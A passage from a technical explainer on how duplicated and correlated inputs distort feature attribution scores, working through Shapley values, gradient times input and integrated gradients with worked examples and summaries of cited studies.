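f′(A, B) = f(A, B, B).

The two models give the same output for every case that can occur in the data, but their inputs have different scores. Kumar and colleagues imagine that B is a sensitive attribute and C a non-sensitive one that correlates perfectly with it. Two auditors checking the same function for fairness could then report different results. With the values in the second row of the first table in this section on added copies, an auditor who lists only A and B would attribute 50% of the total to the sensitive attribute, while one who also lists C would attribute 29% to the sensitive attribute.

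The list of inputs matters for privacy too. In *What makes you unique?*, Seiler, Mase and Owen (2022) use Shapley values to measure how much each field in a database helps to identify a person. Their v measures how far the known fields narrow down the set of people who match. An email address and a phone number, for example, may each narrow the set to almost the same people. They find that when one of two fields is duplicated, the other field's score changes from ½ of what it adds alone plus ½ of what it adds once the first field is known to ⅓ and ⅔ of those amounts, as in Kumar and colleagues' formula for A. On average, a field never narrows the set more after another field is known than it does alone, so a duplicate can lower the other field's score across the whole database but cannot raise it.

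An extra column can duplicate all the others at once. Seiler and colleagues consider a database key, such as a row number, that identifies every person by itself. Fields added after the key contribute nothing. If the original fields are independent, each loses exactly half of its score, because the key comes before it in half of the orders.

Experiments with trained models can show similar changes, but their causes are harder to identify. In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on two inputs, then retrained it with four more columns, two of which were random combinations of the original inputs and two of which were noise. The extra columns had a large effect on the scores from SHAP, a software library that estimates Shapley values, and summing the parts did not recover the original scores. Some of the change may come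 from what the retrained network learned rather than from how SHAP divides the credit.

### How the most informative input can come last

Catav and colleagues give an example in which copying an input moves it from first place to last. Take three independent fair coin flips, f₁, f₂ and f₃, each coded 0 or 1, and let

y = f₁ AND (f₂ OR f₃).

Let v(S) be the mutual information between y and the inputs in S, the number of bits those inputs provide about y. Together, the three inputs provide 0.95 bits. Alone, f₁ provides 0.55 bits, and f₂ and f₃ provide 0.05 each. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f₁ and 0.15 each for f₂ and f₃.

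Catav and colleagues then duplicate f₁ three times and report scores of 0.15 for f₁ and 0.18 for f₂ and f₃. Recomputing the scores shows that these figures require three added copies, so that four columns in all carry f₁:

| Columns carrying f₁ | Score of each of these columns | Score of f₂ and of f₃ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

As the number of columns carrying f₁ grows, their credit is split more ways and each one's score falls quickly. The score of f₂ rises because f₂ is more likely to be added after at least one of these columns. It provides 0.05 bits when added first but 0.16 bits once f₁ is available. The same applies to f₃. With three columns carrying f₁, each still scores slightly higher than f₂ and f₃, but with four, each scores lower than both.

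An input that determines the outcome by itself can't fall behind in this way. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023) proves this for Shapley values based on a measure of dependence that runs from 0 to 1. Before such an input arrives, no other input can add more than it would, and after it arrives, no other input can add anything. It therefore always has the highest score or shares it. If Y equals X, copying X reduces its score from 1 to 1/2, but no other input can overtake it. The reversal in Catav and colleagues' example is possible because f₁ contains only part of the information about y.

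The two papers disagree about whether copying should lower a score. *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* also proves that adding a copy never raises the original's score, and describes this as natural because information becomes less valuable when more inputs provide it. Catav and colleagues accept the Shapley axioms for sharing costs among people who benefit from something, but doubt that the axioms suit a scientist studying a disease.

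In their example, a scientist suspects that a biological mechanism causes a disease and therefore measures many of the proteins that the mechanism triggers. The protein levels rise and fall together, so they behave like the copies of f₁. Each additional measurement lowers the score of every protein in the group, and enough measurements can push the whole group to the bottom of the ranking. With four such proteins in place of f₁, each would score 0.15 and rank below f₂ and f₃, although the four scores add up to 0.59 of the 0.95 bits.

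## What decides how a gradient divides credit between copies?

Shapley values require the model's output for many different sets of inputs, whereas a gradient score needs only the slope of the output at the case being explained. The slope is how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. For a neural network, a single backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs, so gradient scores take little compute even for an image with thousands of pixels.

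The plain gradient score of input i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, where f is the model's output. It measures sensitivity, and takes no account of how large the input is. Gradient times input, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define for any differentiable model, multiplies the slope by the input's value:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

For a linear model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient scores are the weights w₁ and w₂. Gradient times input gives w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, which add up to the output. Neither formula depends on whether the inputs agree across the data, so copies get equal scores only if the model gives them equal weights.

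### Weights that the data leave open

Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a room from two thermometers that always agree. If x is their shared reading, then

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x.

The correct estimate is x, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Here are four such models, with their gradient-times-input scores when both thermometers read 20 degrees:

| Weights | Scores | Shares | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
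|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 10 and 10 | 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 20 and 0 | 100% and 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 and −0.05 | 21 and −1 | 105% and −5% | 1.105 | 1.1 |
| 3 and −2 | 60 and −40 | 300% and −200% | 13 | 5 |

These models give different outputs only when the thermometers disagree. If the first read 20 and the second 0, the models would output 10, 20, 21 and 60. The scores correctly describe how each model responds to cases that never occur in the data.

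Training selects one pair of weights. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is ½(f − y)², where y is the correct output, its slope is (f − y)x₁ with respect to w₁ and (f − y)x₂ with respect to w₂. Because x₁ always equals x₂, these slopes are identical, and every step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore never changes.

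Suppose the weights start at 0.8 and −0.3. Their sum is 0.5 and has to reach 1, so each weight gains 0.25. They end at 1.05 and −0.05, the third model in the table. This model's attributions would credit the first thermometer with 105% of the output and the second with −5%, only because of where the weights started.

If the starting weights are a₁ and a₂, the first thermometer's share ends at ½ + ½(a₁ − a₂). If the starting weights are drawn independently at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share averages 50% over many training runs, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the share's standard deviation is about 71 percentage points.

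More copies make the division of credit more uneven. With k copies, each weight ends at 1/k plus its own starting value minus the average starting value. For ten copies and a starting standard deviation of 0.1, the equal share is 0.1, and weights typically deviate from it by about 0.095. Many copies would then score close to zero, and some would score below it.

The same thing happens in the first layer of a neural network, where each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs. The two copies' weights into any one unit receive identical updates, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. Later layers can still change how much each unit matters, which changes the scores. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) describes the general case, in which gradient descent cannot train some of the weights because the error does not depend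 on them, so the network's behaviour away from the data depends on their starting values.

Smaller starting weights reduce the effect. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers networks with d inputs and starting weights of variance 1/d, a standard choice. Reducing the variance to 1/d² limits the slope to the order of 1/√d in directions where the data never vary.

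### Near copies

If the thermometers sometimes disagree, the data determine both weights, but training may take a long time to find them. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* proves this for linear networks. Adding noise to the data lets training change weights it otherwise could not, but those weights converge slowly.

In the two-input model, training corrects the difference between the weights much more slowly than their sum when the inputs are highly correlated. If the inputs are standardised with correlation r and the learning rate is η, each training step removes, on average, a fraction η(1 + r) of the remaining error in the sum but only η(1 − r) of that in the difference. At r = 0.99 and η = 0.1, these fractions are 19.9% and 0.1%. After 100 steps, the sum is almost exactly right, but about 90% of the error in the difference remains. If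 training stops when the predictions stop improving, the scores will therefore still depend heavily on the starting weights.

### Penalties and units

Many training methods add a penalty for large weights, which can settle the division. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. This can be written as

w₁² + w₂² = ½(w₁ + w₂)² + ½(w₁ − w₂)².

The data largely determine the sum w₁ + w₂, although the penalty lowers it slightly. The data don't constrain the difference w₁ − w₂, so the penalty pulls it to zero and the copies end with equal weights.

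Gradient descent also takes time to shrink the difference between the copies' weights. Each step multiplies the difference by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With η and λ both at 0.01, about 90% of the starting difference is left after 1,000 steps, and less than 1% after 50,000. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* shows the same shrinkage for the untrained weights of its networks.

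Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead. As the table shows, this sum is 1 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and also for weights of 1 and 0. It is the same for every division in which neither weight is negative, so lasso rules out a split of 105% and −5% but doesn't favour any split between 0% and 100% over another. Which of these splits results depends on the fitting procedure. For example, a program that starts both weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time gives all the weight to whichever column it adjusts first.

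The equal split under ridge also requires the copies to be in the same units. Suppose a dataset records each person's height in centimetres as x₁ and in millimetres as x₂, so that x₂ = 10x₁, and the model has to output the height in centimetres. The weights must satisfy w₁ + 10w₂ = 1. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. The millimetre column has ten times the weight and ten times the value, so its gradient-times-input score is 100 times as large, and it gets about 99% of the credit.

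A column with larger numbers needs a smaller weight for the same effect, so it incurs a smaller penalty. Lasso goes further than ridge and gives the millimetre column all the credit. Even without a penalty, plain gradient descent starting from zero divides the credit as ridge does, because its updates to the millimetre column's weight are ten times larger. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each weight's updates by their recent size, which would give the two columns equal weights and shares of about 91% and 9%.

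In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose that a reliable attribution method should give consistent scores to equivalent inputs, such as a height in inches and the same height in centimetres. Under ridge, the centimetre column would get 2.54² ≈ 6.5 times the score of the inch column, or 87% of the total. Standardising both columns before training removes this difference.

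### Flat and tied functions

Even when a model treats two copies identically, the shape of its function can produce surprising gradient scores. Suppose each smoke sensor gives a reading from 0 to 1 and the alarm's output is min(1, x₁ + x₂), which rises with the readings until it reaches 1 and then stays there.

In light smoke, with both readings at 0.3, each input has a slope of 1 and a gradient-times-input score of 0.3. In heavy smoke, with both readings at 1, their sum is 2, and a small change in either leaves the output at 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, and multiplying them by the inputs still gives scores of zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a function of this kind to show that gradients and single-input removal both miss inputs whose effect has levelled off, or saturated. *Not Just a Black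 Box* (2016), an earlier paper on the same method, also points out that a zero slope can make gradient-based scores misleading.

The alarm could also compute max(x₁, x₂). For readings of 0 or 1, this gives the same outputs as min(1, x₁ + x₂), but its slopes are different. The slope is 1 for the larger input and 0 for the other. At a tie, the function has a kink and its slopes are undefined, so the software has to follow a convention, such as giving the whole slope to one input or half to each.

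The result can even depend on how a programmer writes the function. The maximum of two numbers can be written in two ways:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

If the software sets the slope of max(0, z) to 0 at z = 0, then at a tie the first version gives all the credit to x₂ and the second gives it all to x₁. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls a method implementation invariant if two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Gradients normally have this property, but not at a tie. Ties are rare for most pairs of inputs, but exact copies are always tied.

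### Adding up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages each input's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the input's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values.

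For min(1, x₁ + x₂), take a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). At a fraction α of the way along the path, both readings equal α. The output's slope with respect to each reading is 1 until α reaches ½, where the readings sum to 1, and 0 after that. The average slope is ½, so each sensor scores ½, the same as its Shapley value. With k sensors, the output reaches 1 at α = 1/k, and each sensor scores 1/k.

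This equal split depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1, 0), the output is already 1 at the start of the path and the second sensor scores 0. *Greedy PIG* (2023) uses this to avoid selecting redundant inputs. It picks a top-scoring input, sets that input's baseline to its actual value, and recomputes the scores.

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients still give shares of 105% and −5% for the linear model, because the slopes are w₁ and w₂ everywhere on the path. Other methods of this type have the same limitation. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that a method must give each input of a linear model the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) if it meets three conditions: the scores add up to the change from the baseline, an input that never affects the output gets a score of zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. Sengupta and colleagues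 list integrated gradients among the methods that fail their test for equivalent inputs.

This is consistent with a theorem by Sundararajan and colleagues, which shows that integrated gradients are the only method based on a single path that always preserves symmetry. The theorem treats symmetry as a property of the model, so two inputs are symmetric only if swapping their values never changes the output, even when the values differ. The two thermometers are interchangeable in the data, but they are not symmetric in a model with weights 1.05 and −0.05, because swapping readings of 20 and 0 changes its output.

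Integrated gradients do not determine how to divide credit between the inputs of max(x₁, x₂), even though the function is symmetric. The two inputs are equal at every point on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the method only adds up the slopes that the software assigns to ties by convention. Sundararajan and colleagues require a function whose slopes are discontinuous only on a negligible set of points. Max meets this condition because ties are a negligible part of the plane, even though the whole path lies on them. In their summary of the theory, Sarpong and Commey state the condition more strictly, requiring the function to be differentiable along the path itself.

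Moving the baseline off the tie gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the direction of the move. The first input gets all of the 0.9 by which the output rises if the baseline is (0.1, 0), and the second input gets it if the baseline is (0, 0.1).

Near copies can also get very unequal scores. If two thermometers read 20.1 and 20.0 and the model outputs the higher reading, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give them 20.1 and 0. Shapley values that replace a missing reading with zero give them 10.1 and 10. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement for the minimum of two inputs and consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

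### Arbitrary, equal or zero

The three functions give these scores at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Function | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05x₁ − 0.05x₂ | 1.05 and −0.05 | 1.05 and −0.05 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| max(x₁, x₂) | depends on the software | depends on the software |

A division of credit is arbitrary when the data allow many divisions and something unrelated to the data selects one, such as the starting weights, the order or units of the columns, or the convention for ties. In the linear case, the choice of model is arbitrary but the scores are not, because 1.05 and −0.05 are the correct slopes for a model with those weights. The group total is not arbitrary either, because every linear model that fits the thermometer data has weights that add up to 1.

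Two copies get equal gradient scores if the model is symmetric in them and has well-defined slopes. A linear model trained to convergence with a ridge penalty meets both conditions when the copies are in the same units. If the output is flat at a given input, both gradient scores are zero there, whatever the weights.

### Differences between training runs

Experiments with real networks rarely involve exact copies, but several have measured how much scores change when the same network is retrained. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 grid cells. They based the correlations between cells on real ones, then strengthened them in steps to make nine datasets. The outcome was a sum of separate functions, one per cell, so the true contribution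 of every cell was known. For each dataset and each of four training sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million maps, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all.

They then calculated gradient times input for 100 maps that the networks had not trained on, and correlated each network's scores with the true contributions and with the other networks' scores. With 1,000 training maps, stronger correlation between cells did not lower the average agreement, and at first raised it. But the agreement became much more variable, and this variability rose sharply from the sixth dataset onwards. With 1 million maps, the networks agreed closely with each other and with the true contributions at every level of correlation. This would be expected for near copies, because a network can learn their separate weights from enough data.

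Two further results suggest that the networks had learned different functions, not that the scores described them inaccurately. In tests, the scores matched each network's own behaviour about equally well at all levels of correlation. And when Krell and colleagues summed the scores from another method, SHAP, within two-by-two blocks of cells, agreement with the true contributions rose substantially. The networks apparently differed mostly in how they divided credit among neighbouring cells.

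Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separated the effect of starting weights from that of other sources of randomness. They trained pools of 100 networks on each of three tabular and two image datasets. In one pool only the starting weights varied, in another only the order of the training data, and in a third only dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They then took pairs of networks with similar accuracy that predicted the same class for the same case, and measured how many of their top 5% to 25% of inputs overlapped.

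On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap for both plain and integrated gradients. These networks were trained with a squared penalty, but at the reported settings the penalty would shrink an undetermined difference between weights by less than 2% over a whole run. On images, the sources of randomness differed less in their effect. Apicella and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the type of data and the design of the network, which their experiment cannot separate. The image networks also used a learning rate 100 times higher, so the penalty would have erased starting differences much faster. Since the study did not vary the correlation between inputs, it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from redundancy.

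Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report results for a pair of near copies, though with a sampling method for Shapley values instead of gradients. They trained 20 neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 inputs, two of which, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, had a correlation of 0.98. The ranking of these two inputs had a flip rate of 40%, where 50% would mean a random ordering. When they recalculated the scores 20 times for a single network, the ranking never flipped, so sampling noise was not the cause. But 380 of the 435 pairs of inputs had a flip rate above 10%, and many of those were not near copies. Differences in the split between training and test data may also have contributed.

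When data have far more inputs than rows, different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, even if no two columns are alike. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise influenza infection from 60 samples of lung cells, using 4,896 proteins and 138 other molecules. A linear model with these 5,034 inputs has at least 4,974 independent ways to change its weights without changing its output on any sample. The researchers used a version of SHAP that, like integrated gradients, compares the input with a reference, and found that the rankings depended on the random starting weights and the layer sizes.

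*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It ranked genes by their scores in networks trained from different random seeds, and measured how much each gene's percentile rank varied. The median standard deviation was between 5 and 13 percentile points for integrated gradients and between 12 and 19 for a SHAP method, depending on the group of genes. Unrelated rankings would give a standard deviation of 27.8 points. The groups were based on the genes' positions in a regulatory network, not on how redundant they were, so genes with close copies may have moved further.

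## What if the model uses only one of the copies?

A model trained on two copies of an input may use only one of them. On real data, its predictions can be identical to those of a model that uses both, so it is unclear whether the ignored copy deserves any credit. Shapley values can assign it some credit or none, depending on how the value function fills in missing inputs.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and that both are 1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half, so their mean is 0. These two models agree in every case that can occur:

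f = x₁

g = ½x₁ + ½x₂

When both inputs are 1, each model outputs 1. Its average output is 0, so v is 0 with no inputs and 1 with both. The scores therefore depend on v({1}) and v({2}), the values when only one copy is available.

### Two ways to fill in a missing input

An interventional value function takes the missing inputs from random rows of the data, whatever the known inputs are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)] − E[f(X)].

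Here x_S stands for the known values, X_R for the values of the remaining inputs in a random row, and E for the average over rows. To compute this average, we write the known values into many rows, run the model on each altered row and average the outputs. If x₁ = 1 is known, half of the altered rows have x₂ = 1 and half have x₂ = −1. The average output is 1 for f, which ignores x₂, and ½ for g.

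A conditional value function averages only over rows that match the known values:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X)].

Every row with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1, so both models output 1 on all of those rows. The same is true if x₂ is the known input.

| Value function | Model | v({1}) | v({2}) | Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | f | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Interventional | g | ½ | ½ | ½ and ½ |
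| Conditional | f | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Conditional | g | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) find that, for a model with inputs of 0 and 1, the conditional value function gives half of the credit to an input the model never uses.

For any linear model, the interventional Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. When the mean is 0, this equals gradient times input, so it depends on the weights training happened to produce. The conditional Shapley values, however, are ½ each whenever the two weights add up to 1.

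With near copies, the conditional scores depend slightly on the weights. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives a formula for a linear model with two standardised inputs and correlation ρ:

φ₁ = w₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂).

If f = x₁ and both inputs are 1, the unused input x₂ gets a credit of ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. That is 0.45 when ρ is 0.9 and 0.25 when ρ is 0.5, so an input can get a substantial share of the credit even if the model doesn't use it and it isn't a close copy of an input the model does use.

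### Changing a number in the computer

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional value function is the right choice because the inputs cause the model's output. They distinguish a property of the world, such as the temperature of a room, from the number someone enters into the program. Changing one entry leaves the others as they were, even if the quantities they describe always move together. The interventional value function represents this kind of change and requires no assumptions about what causes what outside the computer.

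Rozenfeld also argues that nobody should use the conditional Shapley value for correlated inputs, because it treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. If x₁ caused x₂, one could credit x₁ with v({1}) and x₂ only with what it adds to that. If x₂ caused x₁, one could instead credit x₂ with v({2}) and x₁ only with what it adds. With two inputs, the conditional Shapley value is exactly the average of these two divisions.

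This is a strong objection to reading conditional scores as effects. It is weaker if the scores are meant to show which inputs carry information, because one thermometer can be informative about another without affecting it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats conditional scores as the relevant ones for that purpose.

Software packages also differ in which value function they use. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined their SHAP method with a conditional value function but approximated it with an interventional one, which is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation better than the definition. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the interventional value function by default, whereas *shapr* (2025) describes a package built for conditional values. Two analysts can therefore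 report "Shapley values" for the same model and disagree about whether an unused copy matters.

### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argued that neither value function is right in general. Interventional scores are "true to the model" because they describe how a particular model responds to its inputs. Conditional scores also reflect how the inputs are related, which makes them "true to the data". The paper illustrates the distinction with three experiments.

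Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body-mass index. Body-mass index therefore received no credit under the interventional method, but it did under the conditional method because it correlates with inputs the model uses. Including it among the scored inputs also lowered the other inputs' conditional scores.

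A positive score for an input the model doesn't use could help an auditor who suspects that the model is using other inputs as stand-ins for a sensitive attribute its designers removed. But the score doesn't show that the model was designed to use stand-ins, or even that removing the attribute made any difference. Chen and colleagues note that an auditor could also look for stand-ins by checking correlations directly.

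The second experiment was about people who want to know how to get a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model of the log odds, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, then replaced as many as ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

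That result is nearly guaranteed for this model, because an input's interventional score is exactly how far the log odds fall when the applicant sets that input to its mean. The experiment does show that the conditional ranking can lead an applicant to change something the model ignores, but it doesn't establish that applicants could follow the interventional advice, since many could not change one field of the form without changing others.

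The third experiment favoured the conditional choice. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a lasso model on the data and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once with the conditional version and once with the interventional version. Down to each position, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking did.

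Lasso often keeps one gene from a correlated group and drops the rest, and the one it keeps may not be the one that affects the response. Interventional scores assign zero to the dropped genes. Conditional scores give them some credit, which helps a biologist choose genes for further tests, but they also credit genes that only correlate with the ones that affect the response.

Changing the model had a similar effect. Elastic net combines lasso's penalty with ridge's penalty on squared weights, so it tends to share weight among correlated inputs. When Chen and colleagues applied interventional scores to an elastic net, they recovered about as many of the true genes as with conditional scores on the lasso model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations needed for the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So a scientist can spread the credit either in training or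 in attribution.

### A defect on each side

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". An interventional value function requires running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, as shuffling a column does.

The copies x₁ and x₂ show how badly this can distort the scores. Consider a third model:

h = x₁ + 2(1 + x₁)(1 − x₂).

If the inputs agree, the second term is zero, so h gives the same output as f and g on all real data. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, which never occurs, h outputs 9. Return to the case where both inputs are 1. If only x₁ is known, the interventional value function averages outputs of 1 and 9, giving 5. If only x₂ is known, it averages 1 and −1, giving 0. The Shapley values are then

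φ₁ = ½ × 5 + ½ × (1 − 0) = 3,

φ₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 5) = −2.

These scores are correct for the model, but they depend on an output that no user will see. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. The model discriminates in real cases but behaves differently on the artificial combinations of inputs that the attribution software uses to calculate the scores.

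The conditional scores of h are still ½ each, but they are much harder to calculate for a real model, because the analyst needs to know how the missing inputs vary given every possible set of known ones. Conditional scores also depend on which inputs the analyst lists, as in the experiment with body-mass index.

Chen and colleagues reply that the two value functions answer different questions, so having both is not a flaw in Shapley values. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) recommend interventional scores for understanding a model's functional form and conditional scores for understanding which information its output depends on. They also point out that the coefficients of an ordinary regression raise the same difficulty when inputs are correlated.

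The reply clarifies what each score measures, but it doesn't solve either practical problem. An engineer who chooses the interventional version still has to decide whether the model's behaviour on normally impossible inputs matters. It does if a failed sensor could produce those inputs. A scientist who chooses the conditional version has to trust an estimate. The 2022 survey gives the example of someone 5.879 feet tall. Few rows will match that height exactly, so the analyst has to accept similar heights, assume a distribution or train another model. The resulting estimate is hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown outside artificial data.

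### Four cases for one input

The same disagreement arises when the scores measure accuracy over a whole dataset. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider an outcome that depends on d standardised inputs:

Y = βX₁ + γX₂ + … + γX_d + noise.

They ask how important X₁ is in four cases. Their v(S) measures how much the best prediction from the inputs in S reduces squared error. This resembles the conditional approach, because the best prediction uses everything about the missing inputs that can be inferred from the known ones.

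| Case | Inputs that affect Y | Relationship between inputs | Removal score of X₁ | Shapley value of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only X₁ | independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | only X₁ | exact copies | 0 | β²/d |
| 3 | all except X₁ | independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | all except X₁ | exact copies | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

In case 2, the formula for Y uses only X₁, and the other d − 1 inputs are copies of it. Any one of the d columns reduces the error by β², and adding the rest reduces it no further. Removing only X₁ therefore does not increase the error, and its Shapley value is β²/d. With 100 columns, X₁ gets 1% of the credit even though it is the only input that affects Y.

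In case 4, X₁ has no effect on Y but is a copy of all the inputs that do. The preprint gives its Shapley value as γ²d², which cannot be right. Because all the inputs are equal, the formula for Y becomes

Y = (d − 1)γX₁ + noise.

The inputs together therefore reduce the error by γ²(d − 1)². The scores add up to this total by efficiency and are equal by symmetry, so each is γ²(d − 1)²/d. With ten inputs, the total is 81γ² and each score is 8.1γ². The printed formula would give X₁ alone a score of 100γ², which exceeds the total.

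The correction doesn't affect Verdinelli and Wasserman's argument. An unused input can still have a large Shapley value, and here the value is about eight times the γ² that each influential input would get if the inputs were independent. They conclude that removal scores and Shapley values can both mislead when inputs are correlated.

However, cases 2 and 4 can produce the same data. If β = (d − 1)γ, the outcome in both cases is β times the shared value plus noise. The data alone can't show whether X₁ is the only influential input or the only irrelevant one, so any score computed only from the data must be the same in both cases. The corrected formula does give the same score, since γ²(d − 1)²/d then equals β²/d.

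For near copies, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dividing an input's LOCO score by the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient, β², however strong the correlation. For exact copies, it gives zero divided by zero, which is reasonable because the data do not determine the coefficients.

### No single ranking fits every retrained model

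An interventional score can tell us which copy a particular model uses. But if someone retrains the model, it may use the other copy. Caraker and colleagues prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of the inputs can then have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives input i a higher score than input j, the ranking puts i above j.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
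- Complete: for every pair of inputs, the ranking puts one above the other.

The proof assumes that retraining can produce one model that scores i above j and another that scores j above i. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other, say i above j. If the ranking is stable, i is above j for both models. But the second model scores j higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. The same argument works with i and j exchanged.

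The theorem follows almost immediately once two models disagree about which input scores higher, so it matters when they will. Caraker and colleagues argue that training which treats two interchangeable inputs alike must favour each of them equally often. If the inputs are exact copies, swapping their columns leaves the data unchanged, so each copy is equally likely to score higher. Unless the scores are tied, two independently trained models will therefore disagree half of the time.

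Ridge regression avoids the problem by giving exact copies in the same units equal weights, so their scores are always tied. A program that breaks every tie in favour of the leftmost column always picks the same copy, so its ranking is stable but arbitrary. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, produced 50 identical models when they turned off its random sampling of rows and columns. The rankings varied again when they trained each model on a different sample of the rows.

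They also claim that the theorem applies to conditional Shapley values when two inputs have equal effects and equivalent causal roles. It does not apply to exact copies, because the copies have the same conditional score in every model. With near copies, the ranking can still change between models, but the difference in scores may be tiny. By Rozenfeld's formula, when the two inputs have the same value, the gap between their conditional scores is 1 − ρ times the gap between their interventional scores. For weights of 1.05 and −0.05 and a correlation of 0.98, the conditional scores at x₁ = x₂ = 1 are about 0.51 and 0.49. Exchanging the weights would reverse the ranking, but few readers would draw a different conclusion from it.

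Caraker and colleagues' experiments do not settle the question because they used the SHAP library's interventional mode, which the researchers acknowledge is not an exact test of conditional scores. Two of their simulations also gave different results for how much the inputs' effects must differ before the ranking becomes stable. With a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differed by 0.2, the ranking flipped 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other.

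### How uneven the scores can be

A ranking shows which copy scores higher but not by how much, so Caraker and colleagues also estimate the ratio between the highest score in a correlated group and the other scores. This ratio depends on the type of model.

Boosting trains decision trees one after another, each on the errors that the previous trees left. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) propose that whichever input the first tree uses gains a small advantage that accumulates over later trees. They tested this on groups of five equally important inputs with a correlation of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, the credit became more concentrated on one input. The credit did not become more concentrated when they instead averaged the scores of many independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

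For boosted trees, the theoretical ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²). The derivation assumes that:

- the inputs follow a bell curve and share one correlation ρ;
- an input's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it;
- each split captures all of the chosen input's signal.

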